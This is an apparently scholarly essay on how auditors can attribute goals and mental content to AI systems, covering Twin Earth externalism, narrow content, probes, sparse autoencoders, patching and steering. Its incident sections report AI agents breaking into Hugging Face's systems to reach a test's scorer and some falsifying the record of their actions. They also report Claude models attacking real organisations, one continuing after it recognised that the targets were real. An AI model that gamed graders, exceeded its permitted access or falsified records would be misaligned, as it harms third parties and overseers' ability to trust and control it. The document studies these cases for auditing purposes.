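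The CoinRun network shows that the choice of label can also be wrong. It had an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal, because training adjusted the actor towards situations with high estimates from the critic. When Langosco and colleagues gave the critic images from different stages of the levels, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The estimates were highest when the character was touching the end wall. An auditor who read the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected the character to stop at the wall, but the actor moved it through the wall every time.

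The objection therefore seems right about the chess program but too strong as a general claim. Calling the critic "the reward" was an interpretation, but it led to a prediction that proved false. Internal evidence can rule out many accounts of what a system wants, though it may not narrow them to one.

### Winning the match

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are more sceptical and conclude that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed toward a goal. In one of their examples, a tennis player trying to win a match might want just to win, to win by a certain margin or to win in less than a certain number of minutes. In general, it is hard to tell a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more condition.

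Some of their objections are to behavioural measures. Matt MacDermott and colleagues define a system as directed toward a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that goal optimally. So a mouse that heads straight for cheese in a maze scores highly. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. The measure gives this mouse a score of zero, which is the highest score any mouse could get in that maze.

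The measure also assumes that other agents don't affect what the mouse is trying to do. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to account for what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of AI agents that work together, but it doesn't show that the mice have no definite goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful that a system's internal structure can reveal its goals. Different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so they may share nothing that a probe could learn to recognise. A system also need not represent its whole goal. For example, a mouse might learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and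 a red line, it usually went for the gem.

To test the internal approach, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks in sorting points into two groups. They then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, the probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks don't directly encode their goals.

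The experiment is weak evidence for that. The networks sorted points and took no actions, so they had goals only in a very thin sense. The probes may also have failed because raw weights are hard to learn from, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly acknowledge. Someone could run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it sorted better. If this identified the network's task, the weights must have contained that information, because they determine how the network sorts points.

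Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the framework people use to model it. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. They largely accept the reply that such measures are useful even if they rest on simplified assumptions, as long as researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate.

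A better reply is that a measure can depend on a framework without being arbitrary. Someone has to choose between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but after that the temperature determines the reading. Similarly, once researchers had chosen which goals to compare and assumed that the CoinRun agent was competent, its behaviour showed that it was heading for the right-hand end. Likewise, if the tennis player turns down a safe way of winning narrowly for a risky chance of winning easily, she cares about the margin. There will always be finer distinctions to test, but most don't matter to an auditor.

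Simulations don't avoid the problem either. The CoinRun agent would have passed any number of simulated trials with the coin at the right-hand end. Researchers need some idea of the goals the system might have to know which trials to run.

### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

Investigators recently had to choose between two goals that could explain the same break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI initially reported that the agents had done this to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,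 2026), which found instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in the workings of the scorer, the automated program that would decide whether they had passed.

The intrusion itself fits both motives, so the investigators relied mostly on the reasoning that the agents had written out as they worked. They had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and label every motive that each agent expressed:

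| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two motives are almost equally common, so we can't use these counts to decide between them. The models also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 per cent of agents, it was understanding or getting access to the scorer, and for about 30 per cent it was finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues add that many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, which would have given them little reason to look for a solution. But they found the two motives hard to separate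 in many cases, since an agent could want records of earlier attempts for either reason.

The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk as calling the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) points out that the analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the intrusion. The investigators did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have detected it. However, agents that tried to falsify the record of their actions showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which is some reason to take that reasoning seriously.

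It is also unclear what the agents wanted beyond information. Some ran experiments to help the others at the risk of failing their own tasks, which suggests they wanted more than a passing score for themselves. But some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. One reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero". Another, which still hoped to pass, abandoned a similar experiment because of the risk to its own task.

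Researchers could test these explanations by putting the same model in slightly different situations. They could tell it exactly how the scorer worked and see whether it still looked for solutions, or assure it that it could still pass and see whether it still took risks for the others. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the main model involved.

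## What identical systems share wherever they are placed

Ada and her twin on Twin Earth want different liquids, but both go to the tap when thirsty. Many philosophers who accept that ordinary desires depend on surroundings think the two women also share a kind of content, which they call narrow content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines it as content that a subject's intrinsic properties completely determine, so any exact duplicate has it too. If there is such content, an auditor could in principle read it from a system's weights and activations, and might not need anything else.

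### Two definitions

In 1987, Jerry Fodor defined narrow content by what it does: given a context, it determines a wide content. Write n for the narrow content of Ada's desire for water. Then

n(Earth) = wanting H₂O

n(Twin Earth) = wanting XYZ

Her twin's desire has the same n but a different wide content, because the context is different. A context includes where someone acquired a concept as well as where they are now, so Ada would still want H₂O if she woke up on Twin Earth tomorrow.

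*The Components of Content* (Chalmers, 2002) defines narrow content without starting from wide content. It uses "scenarios", which are complete ways the world could turn out to be, for all that someone could tell by reasoning alone. Each scenario also specifies who the person is and what time it is. The narrow content of a belief is the way it divides these scenarios into those where the person should accept the belief, if they accepted that they were living in that scenario, and those where they should reject it. Chalmers defines this for beliefs and other thoughts that aim to represent the world, but it extends naturally to desires. The narrow content of a desire is then the set of scenarios that would satisfy it.

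Suppose Ada and her twin each want the glass in front of them to contain water. Four kinds of scenario show the pattern:

| What has always filled the lakes around her | What is in the glass | Does she get what she wants? |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | Yes |
| H₂O | XYZ | No |
| XYZ | XYZ | Yes |
| XYZ | H₂O | No |

Both women's desires fit the whole table, although only the top two rows could describe Ada's real situation and only the bottom two her twin's. Fodor defines narrow content as a mapping from the first column to a wide content, such as wanting the glass to contain H₂O. He recognised that this might not deserve the name "content", because nothing can satisfy it without a context. Chalmers defines narrow content as the whole pattern of answers, so his version has its own conditions of satisfaction.

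### The argument from causal powers

Fodor's best-known argument for narrow content is about causes:

1. People's beliefs and desires cause them to act as they do, and do so because of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers are intrinsic to it, so exact duplicates have the same causal powers.
3. Wide content isn't intrinsic, and duplicates can differ in it.
4. So beliefs and desires must also have a narrow content, which duplicates share.

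When Ada and her twin turn on their taps, Ada gets H₂O and her twin gets XYZ. The usual reply to those who see this as a difference in causal powers is that we should compare duplicates in the same surroundings. If Ada and her twin swapped kitchens, each would get what the other had been getting. Similarly, someone who can lift a hundred-kilogram weight on the moon isn't necessarily stronger than someone who can't lift it on Earth.

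*Must Psychology Be Individualistic* describes another of Fodor's examples, in which every particle in the universe is an H-particle when his dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Fodor can change every particle's kind by turning over the dime, but he thinks a physics that used these kinds would be "mad", because the difference does not affect what the particles can cause.

Externalists reply that other relational differences do matter. Burge compares a heart with a similar organ whose function is to pump waste. Even if a surgeon could successfully swap them, a biologist would have good reason to distinguish them, because we usually judge causal powers relative to a normal environment. Fodor later conceded that some extrinsic properties, such as being a planet, affect causal powers, and by 1995 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology. *It Is What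 You Think* (Lalor 1997) rejects altogether the claim that the causal powers of states with content must depend only on local physical structure.

An auditor of AI systems can predict what either copy of the bidding program will do from the input and what the copies share, without settling this dispute about causal powers. If copies A and B swapped places, each would make the bids that the other would have made, because both do the same arithmetic.

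However, they might share only weights and activations, and she could predict the bids by running the program without attributing any content to it. Chalmers accepts that such predictions will often be more accurate. He argues for talking about goals anyway because people may not be able to follow the calculation, and because it doesn't explain why the system acted as it did or what its actions have in common.

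Wide content can be a poor guide to what someone will do, which is a separate reason to want narrow content. In a puzzle of Saul Kripke's, Pierre grows up in France and believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to London, picks up English without translating it, and decides that "London" isn't pretty, never realising that they are the same city. Suppose he also longs to move to Londres. In terms of wide content, he longs to move to the city he already lives in. To predict that he will save up for the journey, we have to describe the city as he thinks of it.

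### A narrow description of the two bidding programs

A narrow description of copies A and B can't mention money or points, or even lots and bids, because the same network could do the same arithmetic on numbers that stood for something else. For the toy version, the description would be roughly that the system receives two numbers, v and s, and gives one signal if 0.8v is greater than s and another if it isn't. The full network also receives a third number, which we know as its remaining credits. If it has a narrow goal, the goal is roughly for this number to end up high.

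An auditor who knows that v is the value of a lot and s is the standing bid can use the toy description to answer some questions about both copies, but not others:

| Question | Copy A | Copy B | Does the narrow description settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it stop bidding on a lot worth 500? | At 400 | At 400 | Yes |
| When would it stop if the weight were 0.5? | At 250 | At 250 | Yes |
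| How high would it go if someone inflated the value to 600? | 480 | 480 | Yes |
| Whose money does it spend? | Its owner's | Nobody's | No |
| What is a winning bid? | A purchase | A move in a game | No |

People affected by the program would care most about the last two questions. If a hospital ran a third copy to buy medicines, a bad bid could leave patients without treatment. The narrow description would still be the same as for the other two copies, and nothing in the weights would distinguish this outcome from losing a game.

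The description also predicts only how the program responds to each input, not which inputs it will get. A and B get the same inputs only by design. A system's surroundings usually affect its inputs, so an auditor who wants to know what A will do next week also has to know something about the exchange.

### Putting narrow content into words

Fodor acknowledged that narrow content, as he defined it, seems impossible to express, because any English phrase for it has a wide content. Some philosophers have suggested putting the phrase in brackets, so that "[water]" stands for whatever is shared by people who think about water and their duplicates. But this would give the same narrow content to everyone who thinks about water, even if they would draw different conclusions from the same discovery. If Ada learned that the lakes had always contained XYZ, she would conclude that water is XYZ, while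 a chemist who uses "water" to mean H₂O would conclude that the lakes had never contained water.

The obvious reply is that we can specify something without having a phrase that means the same. The table of scenarios about Ada's glass specifies part of her desire, and the formula 0.8v > s does the same for the toy program. For a larger system, an auditor could simulate many surroundings and record what the system does in each. The record might be too long to be very useful as an explanation, but that practical difficulty doesn't show that there is nothing to describe.

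A description is a natural way to shorten such a list. Chalmers suggests that for interpretability, we can usually replace "water" with something like "the clear liquid around here" without losing much explanatory power. But "liquid" is open to the same argument as "water". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Ada could have a duplicate in a community where people use "liquid" for very finely ground solids. The words in any description we use to replace "liquid" may have the same problem.

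Chalmers's answer is to describe scenarios only in "semantically neutral" words, roughly those that no Twin Earth story affects. This rules out most names, words for natural kinds, and words people use with deference to experts. Philosophers disagree about whether enough words remain. Money would be especially hard to describe this way, because "tokens that people accept in payment" includes "payment", and "tokens that people hand over to get what they want" still mentions people and their wants.

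A more modest answer is that narrowness comes in degrees. One description is narrower than another if we have to imagine stranger surroundings to find a duplicate it doesn't fit. "The clear liquid around here" is narrower than "water", even if no description is perfectly narrow. The description of the bidding program's goal as a high third number is also narrow only to a degree. It fits in both the exchange and the game, because good bids save credits in both. It wouldn't fit if the program's output were used to set an oven's temperature, but an auditor can reasonably ignore that case if nobody is going to connect the program to an oven.

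The behaviour we want to predict may also be wide. A trading agent, for example, can buy shares only where there are companies and a stock market. If a narrow description lets us predict only that the agent will send a certain string of characters, it seems to leave out the behaviour we wanted to explain.

Defenders of narrow content can divide the explanation in two. What the agent shares with its duplicates explains why it sent the string, and the rules of the market explain why sending it was a purchase. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* argues more generally that narrow classifications can account for the features of psychological explanation that externalists say they miss. A difficulty arises if an agent buys shares through a website one day and by email the next, because the two strings may have nothing in common except being orders for shares. But if the agent reliably chooses whichever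 method works, something inside it must connect the two methods, and a duplicate would have this too. The narrow description should therefore include that connection and not just list the strings.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne object to the idea with the example of Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half has a thought that he would express as "Kit is human", but one thought is about a person on his left and the other is about a wax figure on his right. The thoughts are internally identical and occur in the same person at the same time, so a scenario that specifies only a person and a time can't distinguish them, even though only one is true. Some philosophers reply that the two halves of the brain are really two thinkers, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that this reply doesn't cover. An AI system could easily run two identical copies of a model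 at once, one reading a genuine invoice and the other a perfect forgery. An auditor could label the copies to tell them apart, which should be enough for an audit but may not satisfy a philosopher who wants a general definition.

An auditor should also not expect to read narrow content from a single unit. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, note that a particular brain state could have had a different role in the brain. The same is true of a unit in a network. If an engineer put the toy unit into another network where a positive activation made the program drop out, 0.8v > s would have the opposite effect. So narrow content depends on the rest of the system, even if it doesn't depend on anything outside the system.

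### Moving a model from a test to live use

Suppose Ada moves to Twin Earth without knowing it, and nothing seems different to her. At first, her desires for "water" are still for H₂O, but over years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with her neighbours, they become desires for XYZ. Philosophers call this slow switching. In 1989, Paul Boghossian used it to raise doubts about whether people know what they are thinking. Burge holds that Ada can know what she wants at any given time without being able to tell, by introspection, whether she wanted the same thing before the move.

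Suppose that copy B's goal in the game is to get points, and that on a Monday its developers move it from the game to the exchange without changing its weights. If present surroundings determine its goal, the goal changes that day to getting money. If training history determines it, the goal stays the same unless the developers retrain the program. A slow switch seems to require that the goal depend on something between these two. Ada's years on Twin Earth leave her with memories and habits, but B keeps no records and its weights stay the same. Its hundredth day on the exchange could be internally just like its first, so it is hard to see why its goal would switch on one day rather than another. A language agent that keeps notes between sessions, or a model that developers retrain on live data, is more like Ada.

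B's goal is better described as unchanged, since nothing in B ever represented more than "this number". Even if its goal had switched, the date of the switch would be a bad guide to when safety checks should begin, because B can lose somebody's money with its first bid on Monday. Asking a system about its goals wouldn't reveal the switch, because a purchasing agent might say "I want to save money" before and after a move and be right both times.

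Models sometimes move from a test to the real world by accident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three of the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on another machine. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, so the models initially took the real systems to be part of the exercise.

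Their goal seems to have stayed the same, since they were still looking for the flag. They made the same kind of mistake as an actor who takes a stranger's wallet because he thinks it is a prop. Unlike a description of the bidding programs, a narrow description of these models could include whether they thought they were in an exercise, but it would leave out that they were wrong.

Unlike B, the models also had a chance to notice that the targets were real, because their inputs included signs of it. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four runs but continued the attack, and in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

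A model's duplicates would respond as it does to evidence that a target is real, so an examiner could test for that response by planting such evidence in a sealed environment. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, though it was reviewing its own models and relied partly on their written reasoning. It also warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models respond better. They do show that each model's response is worth testing before deployment.

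### Knowing where a system is deployed

Chalmers describes three ways researchers could deal with externalism when reading a system's attitudes. They could treat facts about the environment as part of the evidence, restrict themselves to narrow content, or use environmental facts when they have them and narrower descriptions when they don't. How well each works for a safety examiner depends partly on how much she knows about where the system runs.

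Chalmers notes that if we add the environment to the evidence, it isn't obvious in advance how to specify it, and some of the relevant facts may be unknown. An examiner who knows that copy A runs on a real exchange has largely overcome the second difficulty, but she still has to decide which facts to include. She can learn from the exchange's rules that A's bids spend real money, but to work out what a language agent wants, she would probably also need to know about the text the model learned from. Her conclusions might then not apply to a copy run elsewhere.

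If an examiner restricts herself to narrow content, her conclusions apply to every copy of the system. This is a great advantage when a developer publishes a model's weights and nobody can predict where people will run it. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes of interpretability, including predicting what a system will do with a given input. But if the examiner knows that a program is buying a hospital's medicines, it would be odd to leave this out of her report.

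The mixed approach suits the examiner best. She could describe once what all the copies share, then work out what it would lead to in each deployment. This is close to Fodor's definition of narrow content, with the deployment as the context, except that she wants to know the system's effects as well as its wide goals. To do this safely, she would have to keep track of which conclusions depend on the deployment, because she could be wrong about it. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that helped run its exercises knew that the machines had internet access. An examiner who concluded that the models would attack only simulated machines would have been relying on the same mistake. If she had concluded instead that they would attack whatever they took to be part of the exercise, she would have had a warning about what could happen if the exercise wasn't cut off from the internet.

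## How interpretability methods give an internal state its meaning

An examiner who wants to describe what all copies of a system share has to translate numbers into words. Activations are unlabeled, so to report that an agent is trying to save money, she needs a way to connect its activations to the words "save money." Interpretability researchers have several ways to do this. They start with numbers inside the network, but usually rely on facts outside it to choose the words.

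### Labels from a dataset

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier that they train on another network's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether copy A of the bidding program represents how much money it has, and that each of its credits pays out £1. She records the activations x in one layer during a few thousand bids. She labels each record "rich" if A's account held more than £1,000 at the time, and "poor" if it didn't. In its simplest form, her probe has its own weights w and a constant b, and answers "rich" whenever

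w · x + b > 0

She adjusts w and b until the probe's answers match the labels as well as possible, then tests it on new records. If it does much better than guessing, the activations carry information about A's account.

The probe would work equally well on copy B, which has the same activations but no money. The auditor chose the label "rich" because she knew about the exchange. If she had studied B instead, she would have trained an identical probe and might have labelled its outputs "winning" and "losing".

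Even when researchers agree about the facts, they can label them in different ways and get different results. In the board game Othello, two players put black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs are turned over to that player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the Othello network mentioned earlier to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which work like the auditor's, did poorly, while non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, did much better.

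Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. These were the best results in any layer:

| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the likeliest colour | Black, white, empty | 61.8% |
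| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. For a square with a disc on it, let s be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour is

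c = s × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it can't multiply s by t, even if the network represents both. A non-linear probe can learn to multiply. Its success with "black" and "white" therefore doesn't show that the network itself ever works out which discs are black.

Grzankowski compares this with the old dispute about whether frogs represent flies, shadows or nutritious things, and expects careful experiments to narrow down what a network represents. The result seems to help narrow this down, and it isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello had learned very similar features of the board.

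But the researchers chose the word "mine," and "belongs to whoever moves next" would fit the results equally well, because the network predicts moves for both players. It was trained to predict legal moves, not to win. An auditor who concluded from "mine" that the network wanted to keep its discs would be relying on the label. It is also unclear whether the network represents discs, since its training games were only lists of randomly chosen legal moves. Grzankowski suggests that it might instead represent something abstract, the Othello board.

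### Labels from annotators and from effects

To train a probe, a researcher has to decide what to look for. Sparse autoencoders let her put off that decision. A sparse autoencoder is a network that takes in another network's activations x, turns them into a much longer list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild x from z. In one common form, its training keeps the following quantity small:

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (sum of the numbers in z)

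The numbers in z can't be negative, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises large ones. The penalty pushes nearly all the numbers to zero, so only a few units are active for any input. Ideally, each unit responds to one thing a person can recognise.

Chalmers's main example is *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. To name a unit, an annotator looks at the texts and pictures that activate it and works out what they have in common. There were too many units for people to do this, so Claude did much of it. Just under half the units seemed interpretable.

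The names given to units are less reliable than they seem. The unit named for the Golden Gate Bridge can also activate for other bridges. Another unit is called "sycophancy" because it is active when the model is sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept. The name also depends on what the annotator knows about the examples. If a unit in the bidding program were most active when the account was full, an annotator with the exchange's records might call it "has plenty of money", while one who had seen only the game might call it "winning".

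Activation patching finds out which activations matter for a particular answer. In a study that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer gave this answer, then put back the original activations in one place at a time. Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the corrupted run, and 0.7 once the researchers have restored a certain layer. That layer has recovered

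(0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 75 per cent

of the difference. Meng and colleagues found that certain activations in a middle layer were especially important. By altering that layer, they got the model to say that the tower was in Rome, and even to advise people who wanted to see it to fly there.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes editing a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edit may have changed the model's habits with words more than a belief about the tower's location, because models edited this way don't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Describing an internal state as a belief about a place also depends on what the words in the prompt refer to. If people on Twin Earth used "Paris" for a different city, patching an identical model there would give identical numbers, even though the state would concern a different city.

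In steering, a researcher adds some multiple α of a chosen direction d to the activations while the network is running:

x′ = x + αd

When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge unit in this way, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. Nanda and colleagues used steering to change single squares from "yours" to "mine" in 1,000 unfinished games of Othello. Without steering, the network was still predicting moves for the original board, so it made an average of 2.72 errors per position about which moves would be legal on the altered board. Steering reduced the average to 0.10. This is much better evidence for a label than a correlation is, because the label led to a prediction that could have failed.

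Even so, the researchers needed to know what the outputs stood for. The Othello network chooses among 60 symbols, which people treat as squares on a board. Similarly, if steering made the bidding program send higher numbers, an auditor would need to know that those numbers were bids of real money before she could say it was spending more freely.

Some methods produce descriptions in words. A researcher can copy activations from one run of a language model into another run and prompt the model to explain what they mean. She can also train a model to describe activations, using examples she already knows how to describe. The words come from the text the describing model learned from, or from the researcher's own descriptions. If her descriptions were all about auction houses, the model would probably output "money" for both copy A and copy B.

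### What a state correlates with, and what it brings about

Chalmers identifies two kinds of principles that most theories of mental content use to connect a state with what it represents. Information principles are based on what the state correlates with, and use principles on what it causes. Probes rely on information principles, as do annotators who name a unit after the texts that activate it. Patching and steering rely on use principles.

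Neither the information an internal state carries nor the way the network uses that state seems to be enough to determine its meaning. Smoke carries information about fire, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, but that information plays no part in what the smoke does. A network could likewise carry information that it never uses. Chalmers adds that information works less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy, and that the way a state is used often leaves several interpretations open.

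Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines them and adds a condition. Suppose a system S performs a task D, and its earlier layers turn each input s into activations h(s), which its later layers turn into an output. The activations represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: S uses this information to perform D.
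3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

A network can use a representation to a greater or lesser degree. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues' network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, so it can't always have derived the moves from the full board. But steering the board representation still worked on late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The network may have combined more than one way of finding legal moves.

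Harding explains the misrepresentation condition with a hypothetical error. A language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model can represent a noun as a verb. If we know only what a state correlates with, we could always avoid calling it wrong by changing its label. Instead of "verb", we could say that the state means "verb, or the word 'waltzes' in that sentence", which would make it correct every time. We could likewise relabel the Golden Gate Bridge unit to include the other bridges that activate it.

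To say that the model has made a mistake, we need a standard for what it should have done. Harding takes this standard from the task, which includes a measure of how good each output is. Like the scores in the practice auctions, this measure isn't among the network's weights or activations. So an auditor who says that an internal state is mistaken relies on what people trained or built the network to do.

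Some philosophers think the condition is unnecessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Chalmers sees it as a test that a theory of content should pass, not as part of what determines what a state is about. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, doesn't require it for beliefs either. Its requirements are that beliefs be mostly true, fit together, occur across different subjects and guide what the model does.

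The condition that a state can be mistaken has to change for goals, because a desire isn't mistaken when the world fails to match it. When copy A buys a fake painting, its estimate is wrong, but its goal isn't. The closest equivalent for goals is that the system must be able to fail to get what it is aiming for. The information a state carries is also a poor guide to goals. People tend to want water when they have none, so thirst correlates with a lack of water. An auditor looking for goals therefore has to rely mainly on how the system uses the state.

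### From a concept to an attitude

The example of *kill* and *humans* showed that an auditor needs to know more than which concepts are active in an agent. The auditor also has to work out how the concepts fit together into a proposition, and then what attitude the agent has to that proposition.

Researchers have made some progress in getting from concepts to propositions. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France, an auditor may find all four names represented in the activations but be unable to tell who lives where. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names of people and another to find countries, then used a "binding" probe to match each person with a country. This let them recover propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy*, but only propositions of a few kinds that they chose in advance.

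The step to an attitude is harder, because the same proposition can have opposite effects. Suppose an auditor finds where a purchasing agent represents the proposition that a certain invoice is paid, and uses steering to strengthen it. What should happen depends on the agent's attitude to the proposition:

| Attitude | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| Belief | Stop trying to pay |
| Goal | Try harder to pay |
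| Prohibition | Hold back the payment |
| Supposition | Work out what would follow, without acting |

The test works only if there is an invoice the agent could pay and steering strengthens the attitude, not just the concepts in it. Otherwise the agent might only start talking about invoices, as Claude talked about the bridge.

Chalmers's proposal for a "thought logging" system would require all these steps. His sample log for a chess player records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log might be impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, and so has infinitely many beliefs. The logger could instead record only the thoughts that are active at the time, or search for those that matter to the person reading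 the log. Chalmers would also like it to record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

In January 2025, he found that no existing method came close to this, especially for attitudes other than belief. Activation patching had dealt with facts one at a time. Probes need examples with known answers, so a researcher training a probe for goals would need independent information about the system's goals. Sparse autoencoders can find things nobody was looking for, but they are better at finding concepts than propositions. The reasoning that some models write out before they answer may state goals in plain English, but it often misdescribes why a model answered as it did and probably leaves a lot out.

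Researchers have since done some work on other attitudes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, May 2026) still reports few attempts to identify desires from internal representations, but it discusses a study of intention by Williams. One internal state Williams considers is a "function vector", which researchers calculate by averaging the outputs of certain parts of a model over many examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Its presence leads the model to do that task. Williams also considers "output features", which directly affect how likely the model is to write particular words.

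Williams finds that both are like intentions in that they direct what the model does, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten places ahead. It is less clear that they involve commitment, because when a model has settled on ending a line of verse with "hat", the rejected rhyme "cat" can still affect how it writes the line. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and choose a main plan that leaves it open. So the influence of "cat" doesn't show that the model lacks an intention, and looking at the feature alone may not settle whether it has one.

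### Whether to start from the inside

Grzankowski argues that researchers have to look inside an AI system because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. When a child passes a test of intelligence, we can assume that her brain works much like those of adults who pass it, but we can't make the same assumption about a language model.

One of Grzankowski's examples is the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that says John and Mary went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how it does this. Some parts of the network detect that "John" occurs twice, others stop the model from choosing a repeated name, and others copy out the remaining name. Grzankowski concludes that the model isn't showing any grasp of giving, such as the knowledge that people don't usually give things to themselves. Similarly, an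 auditor would want to know whether an agent that refuses dishonest orders is considering the harm to customers or just reacting to a few forbidden words.

Behavioural tests can also reveal shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with some questioners who knew the answers and some who didn't, and discovered, without examining his brain, that he was responding to cues people gave him by accident. But the investigators had to think of the right test, and internal evidence can suggest one. Once we know that GPT-2 Small rules out repeated names, an obvious test is to try sentences in which the right answer is a repeated name.

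Grzankowski's own account of representation also depends on facts outside a system's internal structure. He draws on Fred Dretske, who holds that a state in an animal represents fruit if it reliably occurs when fruit is present and has come to make the animal reach *because* of this correlation. An auditor can find similar correlations in a network, but whether training preserved one for that reason depends on the network's history, which the chance-made copy of the bidding program lacks even though it has all the same correlations.

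In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) are confident that language models have beliefs and desires because of what the models say and do. They argue that finding a representation with interpretability tools is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a model has a mental state.

Cappelen and Dever argue that a speaker can follow the rules of grammar even if her brain doesn't contain them. They first imagine a speaker whose brain contains the rules in a "Chomsky module", named after the linguist Noam Chomsky. She talks using quick shortcuts, which the module checks and corrects at idle moments. Cappelen and Dever think she is still following the rules, although someone who scanned her brain while she was talking would find only the shortcuts. They then move the module out of her head. A linguist or the habits of her community could correct her instead, and she would still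 be following the rules.

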